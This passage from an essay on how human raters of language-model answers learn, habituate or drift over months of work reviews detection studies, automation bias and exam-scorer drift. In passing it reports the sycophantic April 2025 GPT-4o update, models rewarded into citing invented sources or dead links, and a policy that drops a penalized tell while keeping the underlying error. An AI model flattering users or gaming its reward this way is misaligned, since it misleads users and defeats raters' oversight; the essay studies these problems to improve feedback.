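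So seeing the answers was probably not enough by itself, but several other differences could explain the improvement. The second group had the guide and a reason to try harder. It probably also practiced for longer, since a player with an average score would have needed about 240 rounds to earn full credit. After 50 rounds, players could choose what kind of text to judge. Recipes were the most popular choice and the easiest, so some of the apparent learning may have come from switching to easier texts.

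In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to two groups to isolate the effect of feedback. Each participant saw 17 pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Half learned the right answer after every pair, and the others learned only their overall results at the end.

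Participants who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. Their accuracy also rose over the trials. The researchers estimated that each further trial multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05, which would raise someone's accuracy from 55% to about 74% over 16 trials. The group without feedback did not improve, and its members were right less than half the time when they were most confident.

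These participants got no guide and no bonus for high scores, so feedback can work without either. Their results may differ from those of the game's first group because comparing two complete texts is easier, or because the model's style was more recognizable. They improved within a single session, so the study doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to a different model.

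| Readers | Model text | Practice | When they saw the right answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, untrained | GPT-3 | 5 texts | Never | 50% correct |
| Clark and colleagues, three examples | GPT-3 | 3 examples, then 5 texts | After each example | 55% correct |
| Dugan and colleagues, basic instructions | Mostly GPT-2 | 30 minutes | After each round | No improvement over time |
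| Dugan and colleagues, guide and credit for score | Mostly GPT-2 | Many rounds | After each round | Improved over time |
| Milička and colleagues, no feedback | GPT-4o | 17 pairs | Never, only a total at the end | 55% correct, no improvement over time |
| Milička and colleagues, feedback | GPT-4o | 17 pairs | After each pair | 65% correct, improved over time |
| Russell and colleagues, selected experts | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | 300 articles | Never | Majority correct on 299 |

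The scores on GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now mainly of historical interest, and the newest model in the table dates from 2024. The effect of feedback on learning will probably stay relevant longer than the scores, because it depends less on which model wrote the text.

### Why reading a lot of model text may not be enough

Exposure alone may not teach people to recognize model text. Milička and colleagues found no advantage for frequent users of language models over occasional ones in either group they studied. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) likewise states that seeing more mixed human and AI content online does not improve detection. However, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a study in which teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% after a little exposure and self-training.

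The experts may have done so well without feedback during the study because of how they had encountered model text before. People who scroll through a website usually don't know which posts a model wrote, so they can't connect a phrase with its source. An editor who corrects model text knows its source, has to read it closely, and also reads plenty of text by people for comparison. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it fits both the success of the editors and the failure of the daily user who worked in finance.

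Raters also know that a model wrote nearly everything they read, and the ones who write example answers practice something close to editing. This should help them learn what model text looks like, but it does not help them learn which answers are false, because on most projects nobody tells them later that a source did not exist or a program failed. Those raters are like the Czech participants without feedback, who kept their mistaken theories and were sometimes most confident when they were wrong.

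Calibration in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project gave raters feedback, but it could cover only faults the researchers had noticed. A developer could give feedback on faults that raters can check by planting a few false claims in each batch and revealing them afterwards.

### Three explanations for improvement on the job

A team's results can improve over a long project even if no individual rater has learned anything. The developer may have issued better instructions, or the less capable raters may have left. Their departure is self-selection if they chose to leave.

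All three explanations apply to tasks like the one in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). Paid workers chatted with a model and tried to provoke unsafe replies. They tagged every reply as safe or unsafe, and for unsafe ones they guessed how much of the population would object. Three other people then verified the labels. On average, about two of the model's roughly seven replies in each of the 5,784 conversations were unsafe.

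In an invented example, workers in such a project get an average of 2 unsafe replies in their first conversation, while workers on their tenth get 4. The workers who stayed for ten conversations had already averaged 3 in their first, so self-selection accounts for 1 of the 2 additional replies. The instructions also changed during the project, and newcomers who started after the change averaged 2.6 instead of 2. If the new instructions helped everyone equally, they account for another 0.6. That leaves 0.4 for learning, a fifth of the apparent improvement.

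The calculation requires records of who did each task and when, and it requires some newcomers who joined before the instructions changed and some who joined after. It also assumes that the later newcomers were as capable as the earlier ones and that the model stayed the same.

Provoking a model also differs from ranking its answers. A worker may get more unsafe replies by learning to ask better trick questions, without getting better at recognizing an unsafe reply. The worker might also just tag more replies as unsafe, which other people can help detect by verifying the tags. Even a clear learning effect in this work would be only indirect evidence that raters learn to choose the better of two answers.

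### Recognizing model text is different from judging it

In the detection studies, readers judge who wrote a text, but a rater usually chooses between two answers by the same model or by two versions of it. Recognizing that a model wrote both does not help the rater choose. A telltale sign of model writing helps only if it appears in only one answer or is much stronger in one, and if it usually accompanies a real fault.

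In an invented example, a user asks what 180 °C is in Fahrenheit, and a model writes two answers that both end with three baking tips.

- Answer A begins by explaining that oven temperature is "crucial" to good baking, gives the temperature as 356 °F and wishes the user a wonderful time in the kitchen.
- Answer B gives the temperature as 392 °F and goes straight to the tips.

An expert would recognize both answers as model text. Both contain the same three tips, so the tips give no reason to prefer either answer. Only Answer A uses the word "crucial" and ends cheerfully, and a rater who is tired of these habits may prefer Answer B. But Answer B wrongly converts 180 °C to 392 °F, which is 200 °C. The correct figure is 356 °F (180 × 1.8 + 32), and a newcomer who does this calculation will choose better than an expert who relies on style.

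Suppose Answer B also credits its figure to a "Journal of Home Baking" that does not exist. This sign of model text appears only in Answer B, and an invented source is itself a fault. A rater who has learned to distrust such sources has good reason to check the figure and would then find the error.

Knowing more tells can make a rater more or less accurate, depending on how often a tell appears in only one of the two answers and how often that answer is the worse one. Suppose a tell appears in only one answer in 30% of pairs, and that answer is the worse one in 70% of those pairs. A rater who would otherwise choose correctly on 60% of those pairs gains 10 percentage points on them by always rejecting the answer with the tell, or 3 points over all pairs. If the tell is unrelated to quality, the same rule lowers the rater's accuracy on those pairs to 50%, a loss of 3 points over all pairs.

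In older models, the signs that gave away model text overlapped more with its faults. Players of the sentence game most often suspected a model because of common-sense errors, irrelevant sentences and contradictions, which were also the most reliable clues. A recipe that told the cook to mix in cream but did not list cream as an ingredient was both recognizable as model text and faulty as a recipe. The editors who judged the 2024 articles relied mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important clue for the editors, so the editors' near-perfect record does not show whether they would have caught a false claim.

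People may also like the text they have learned to recognize. The Czech participants chose the more readable text in each pair before guessing who wrote each, and they picked GPT-4o's about 70% of the time. Feedback made them better at recognizing the model's text but did not significantly change how often they found it more readable. Similarly, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which readers rated AI-generated poems higher than human ones for rhythm and beauty, although they could not tell which were which.

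Preferring readable text is reasonable if the rater was hired to judge readability. Still, the finding shows that someone can learn to identify a style without coming to penalize it. Anthropic's raters often preferred replies with dead links despite warnings about them, so even a sign of model text that is clearly a fault may not affect which reply a rater chooses.

If raters penalize a tell, training can remove it without removing the fault it signals. Suppose raters come to dislike "crucial", and answers containing it are also more often wrong. The reward model can learn to give the word a low score, and the policy can then avoid it but still convert temperatures incorrectly, so raters would lose a useful warning sign. The guidebook experiment had a similar effect on the expert who could no longer recognize any of the model's articles.

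### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and explained why in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before a release, experts at OpenAI talk to the new model to look for problems that other tests might miss. Some had said that this version felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But tone was probably part of what made the model sycophantic, so they may have noticed a sign of the sycophancy without recognizing it.

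The automated evaluations were mostly positive, and the small group of users who tried the update in a test against the existing model seemed to like it. OpenAI's release process included no evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and the testers' impressions were the only reason to hold back the update. OpenAI released it, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

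The case suggests that experienced readers can notice changes that other measures miss. The testers could compare the new model with their memory of earlier ones, which gave them an advantage over raters who compare two answers from the same policy, since both answers may be equally flattering. Someone who has read a model's answers for months could do the same if the rating interface let them report a change.

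This is only one case, and OpenAI wrote the account after it knew that the concern was justified. The company does not report how many testers were worried or how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If testers say that most new models feel off, their comment about this one was a weak warning. The testers were also internal experts with time to explore the model, so paid raters working through a queue of comparisons might have noticed less.

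OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the combined changes may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users can like flattery for the same reason raters do. The testers' comments were not part of the reward. An experienced reader's unease can improve the model only if the developer finds out what caused it and turns that into a guideline, a test or a set of comparisons.

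## Whether long exposure dulls or shifts raters' judgment

A paid rater who reads thousands of answers from similar models may lose the sense of contrast that helped OpenAI's testers notice something odd about the GPT-4o update. After a while, the rater may see an invented link as a normal part of an answer.

The strongest argument for habituation is that noticing a very common fault rarely helps a rater choose between answers. In a side-by-side comparison, an invented link can decide the choice only if exactly one answer has it. If half of the model's answers contain such a link, independently of one another, this happens in 50% of pairs. If training rewards the links until 90% of answers contain one, it happens in only 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and in 81% both answers have one. Raters then have less reason to look for invented links, especially since checking takes time and on most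 projects nobody points out the ones they miss. Once raters stop noticing, training no longer penalizes the links, so they can become even more common. All the raters on a project read similar answers, so they could all grow used to the same fault, and pooling their choices would not correct it.

Each step is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence in raters. Lambert's textbook lists the effect of repetitive labeling on preferences as an open question. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed the same people through months of comparing models' answers. The three students in Abdulmumin and colleagues' study labeled tweets, and their schedules may explain why their agreement fell. The best available evidence therefore comes from other kinds of work.

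### Four ways exposure could change a rater

Besides causing habituation, long exposure could make raters like familiar text, rely on a model that is usually right, or change the standard they use to judge each answer. The table gives the expected change in discernment (d′) and strictness (c).

| Mechanism | Discernment (d′) | Strictness (c) | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Falls for the repeated fault | Falls | The rater still notices unfamiliar faults |
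| Liking what is familiar | Unchanged if good and bad answers are equally familiar in style, lower if bad ones are more so | Falls | The rater also grows fonder of harmless habits, such as a standard opening |
| Relying on a model that is usually right | Falls for faults that need checking | Falls | The rater catches the faults again when told to check |
| Moving standard of comparison | Unchanged | Rises after better answers, falls after worse ones | The change reverses when the rater goes back to the earlier kind of answer |

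Suppose a new rater approves 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If the rater comes to like the model's style, those figures might rise to 88% and 53%. The rater is now much more lenient (c falls from −0.29 to −0.63) but still distinguishes good answers from bad about equally well (d′ remains about 1.1). In a side-by-side choice between two equally familiar answers, this rater would do as well as before. If only one answer has the familiar style, that answer gains an unearned advantage.

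Relying on the model instead of checking its answers does more damage. Suppose a rater checks the sources in 75% of answers and rejects any answer found to have an invented one. The rater approves 80% of sound answers, and also 80% of answers with invented sources that they don't check. This rater approves 20% of all answers with invented sources. If the rater later checks only 25% of answers, they approve 60% of those with invented sources. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish sound answers from bad ones, falls from 1.68 to 0.59, and their c falls from 0 to −0.55, which means they lean towards approval. A habituated rater could produce the same numbers but may need a different remedy. A rater who has stopped checking may only need more time or a rule that requires checking, while one who no longer notices links may need practice with feedback.

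When raters' standards shift over time, it hardly affects which of two answers they prefer, but it can make both seem disappointing. This may have happened with Anthropic's raters after they had grown used to better models.

### Practice does not cure overreliance

Research on automation offers the best evidence about reliance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people who work with automated systems and decision aids. Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means making mistakes because of an imperfect aid, either by missing a problem it did not flag or by following its wrong advice.

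The review concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent it. This fits Anthropic's experience with dead links.

Skywork's raters had a similar task to the people in these studies, because a model had already marked many answers as correct or incorrect. Most raters get no such advice when they choose between two answers, but a confident claim with a citation can also lead them to trust an answer instead of checking it. People become complacent when several tasks compete for their attention, so Anthropic's raters, who had to write messages as well as judge replies, were probably more prone to complacency than OpenAI's summarization raters of 2020.

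The review suggests that raters will not start checking sources on their own after a few months, but it does not show that overreliance grows with tenure. Complacent experts may have been just as complacent when they were novices. If the same is true of raters, their d′ would start low and stay low rather than gradually decline.

### A preference for typical text

Raters seem to like familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in the first HelpSteer dataset. They cite psychological research showing that people like things they have often encountered, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to process.

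They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts, with equal ratings for correctness. As a measure of typicality, they used the probability that a base model (a text predictor before post-training) assigned to each answer, averaged over its tokens. They then modeled the reward as

r = r_true + α log π_ref + noise,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and π_ref is its probability under the base model. A positive α means that raters reward typical text even when it is no more useful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 means that raters would prefer one of two equally useful answers 57% of the time if its average log-probability were 0.5 higher.

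Training can turn this mild preference into a strong one. Zhang and colleagues show that the ideal policy for this reward raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the preference and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes about coffee 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, γ is 2, and after training the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%.

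The measured preference for typical text may not come from rating work. Raters have read ordinary prose all their lives and may have had this preference on their first day. The estimate pools everyone's ratings, so it cannot show whether any rater's taste changed. Answers rated equally correct may also differ in usefulness, because the more typical one may have been clearer or the raters may have missed an error.

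A dataset that records who rated each item and when would allow a better test. Researchers could estimate α separately for each rater's early and late work, using the probability of the text under the policy as well as under a base model. If raters increasingly favored phrases typical of the policy but not of ordinary prose, exposure on the job would be a likely cause.

### Inconsistent raters were more lenient

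Ghafouri and colleagues came closer to measuring change because they compared scores from the same person. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference.

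These repeats show that people's scores were unstable, but not whether they tended to rise or fall over time. If exposure had made people more lenient, most of their later scores should have been higher, but the researchers do not report this comparison. With 44 independent cases, about 30 would have to change in the same direction to make chance an unlikely explanation. This test would still cover only the short period over which people contributed to the dataset.

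Removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms dataset flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. For this dataset, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing each person's scores for similar prompts. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another request for much the same thing. People whose inconsistency was below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the others did.

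This gap is between different people, so it does not show that anyone became more lenient. The inconsistent participants may have been inconsistent and lenient from the start. Part of the gap may also come from the scale, since a person who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even without reading carefully. The participants also judged users' requests rather than competing answers.

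The result still matters for tenure because it suggests that careless errors may not cancel out. If raters became less consistent over several months, they could err toward approving harmful content, and collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

### Examination scorers drift in different directions

Education researchers have studied changes in raters' standards for decades. Exam scorers, like the raters in OpenAI's 2020 project, often receive training and apply written criteria to many answers to similar tasks. But each essay has a different author, so scorers don't see one model's habits thousands of times. They also usually give absolute scores, and the students are not trained to please them.

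The longest of these studies followed a Finnish speaking test for second-language learners from 2009 to 2019. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024) analyzed 45 scoring sessions with 104 raters and 59,899 examinees. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience. Those who skipped sessions were more likely to score inconsistently, which the researchers link to losing touch with the other raters.

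The slight leniency could come from habituation, growing familiarity with learners' speech, or changed expectations of learners. Habituation explains the effect of skipped sessions less well, since a dulled response should recover with time away. Regular contact with other raters may matter more than a rest from the material, although people who skip sessions may differ from those who attend.

Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay scorers moved toward the group's average over five periods. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scoring stayed stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, scorers became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The company estimates that the combined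 drift changed students' results by less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Its business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in reporting stability, but the small effect is plausible if strict and lenient shifts partly offset each other.

Retraining has only partly solved the problem. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reviews several attempts. Lumley and McNamara found that differences in severity remained after two training sessions. Wilson and Case gave scorers feedback on their severity every half day, but their standards still shifted. Hoskens and Wilson gave feedback through team leaders, but according to Park, a controlled comparison did not show that it worked. Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer found that trained scorers were more reliable than untrained ones, while earlier experience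 made no difference.

That last result suggests that preparation affects agreement among scorers more than experience does. It does not show whether experienced scorers judge better, because scorers can agree on the wrong score.

Most of these studies measured severity, which corresponds to c, and Park notes that few had examined whether scorers' discrimination, the counterpart of d′, changed over time. In Park's simulations, a statistical model estimated each scorer's standards and sorted essays into quality levels. Changes in severity hardly affected the model's accuracy, but changes in discrimination had a larger effect. Severity also matters little in side-by-side choices, so drift in severity, the best-documented kind, is the least likely to harm preference data.

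### Workers who kept their accuracy

The strongest evidence for stability comes from online workers who labeled pictures. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected workers to tire or to do the minimum needed for payment. They analyzed three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk that ran for three to nine months, and focused on workers who had completed at least 100 batches.

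| Task | Workers | Average accuracy at the start | Average accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing descriptions of parts of a picture | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about a picture | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other people's questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers changed by only about 3 percentage points on average, so large changes in opposite directions were not cancelling out in the averages. Workers who checked questions and answers also got about 25% faster, from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4.

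The checking task is the most similar to rating, but much simpler. Workers saw a picture with a short question and answer, and decided whether the question was relevant and the answer correct. They could see the evidence quickly, other people had written the text, and no model was learning from their approval. Hata and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to more complex work such as editing an essay.

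Most of the checkers also had less exposure than the word "months" suggests. The median worker in the table completed 181 batches of 50 items, which is about 9,000 verdicts and nine hours of work at three minutes a batch. The busiest 1% of description writers worked far longer, the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

The researchers scored each worker's accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, so they could have missed a change that all workers shared. To test this standard, they had new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months after the original collection. The new majority matched the old one 99.3% of the time, so a large shared shift is unlikely.

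Overall accuracy can still hide a change in how leniently one worker judges. Suppose 88% of the items are sound, and a worker approves 92% of the sound ones and 40% of the faulty ones, for an accuracy of 88.2%. If the worker later approves 95% of the sound items and 55% of the faulty ones, accuracy rises to 89.0%, almost exactly the measured change, even though the worker now misses more than half the faults. The worker has mainly become more lenient (c, the measure of bias, falls from −0.58 to −0.89), but has also become slightly worse at telling sound items from faulty ones (d′ falls from 1.66 to 1.52). Publishing separate results for sound and faulty items would show whether this had happened.

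The writers' sentences did become more alike. The share of distinct two-word sequences in consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of the description writers and 2% of the question writers relied on generic sentences that fit almost any picture. Those sentences were true, so accuracy did not suffer. A rater might similarly find a quick routine that produces acceptable choices, such as favoring the better-organized answer, and the developer's checks might never detect it.

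A higher accuracy requirement did not make workers more accurate. In an experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues randomly required either 96% or 70% accuracy on hidden test items, and told only some workers their current score. Average accuracy stayed between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups. Of the 267 workers who faced the 96% requirement and could see their score, 200 left after falling below it instead of adapting.

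The hidden items were deliberately obvious, such as a picture of a woman in a white dress with the description "A very tall sailboat". They tested whether raters were still paying attention, and a rater can pass them for months without being able to spot a journal that doesn't exist.

### Settling early into a routine

Raters may settle into a way of working within days and keep it, rather than getting better or worse over time. Hata and colleagues could predict the accuracy of question writers' final work from their first five tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the group's average for everyone. Many workers had a short learning period and then stayed consistent.

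If preference raters behave this way, d′ and c should change during training and the first few days, then level off while speed keeps rising. The steady preference in OpenAI's 2020 anchor comparisons fits this pattern, although a small change could have gone undetected. The growing share of "unsure" ratings for Llama 2 does not contradict the pattern, because the answers being rated were changing too.

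Early settling has stronger direct evidence than continued learning or habituation because the evidence comes from repeated measurements of the same people. It also agrees with the Czech study, in which participants who got no feedback did not improve. It is the most reasonable default assumption for raters with fixed guidelines and little feedback.

The assumption is weaker for long, fluent answers. A worker who glances at a picture can save a second without losing accuracy, but a rater who gets 25% faster may have stopped opening links. Whether that happens probably depends on pay, time limits and how often someone reviews the work. Of the ways exposure could lower d′, relying on answers without checking them has the most support, since neither expertise nor simple practice protects people from it. Raters may also come to respond less to the faults themselves, but no study has tested this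 in people who compare model answers.

A rater whose judgment is stable can still become less useful if habits formed while rating an early policy don't suit a later one. The rater's d′ on current answers would then fall, even if their judgment of the old answers hadn't changed. Developers could guard against this by retraining raters whenever the policy changes noticeably, with examples of the new policy's faults and feedback on what each rater missed.
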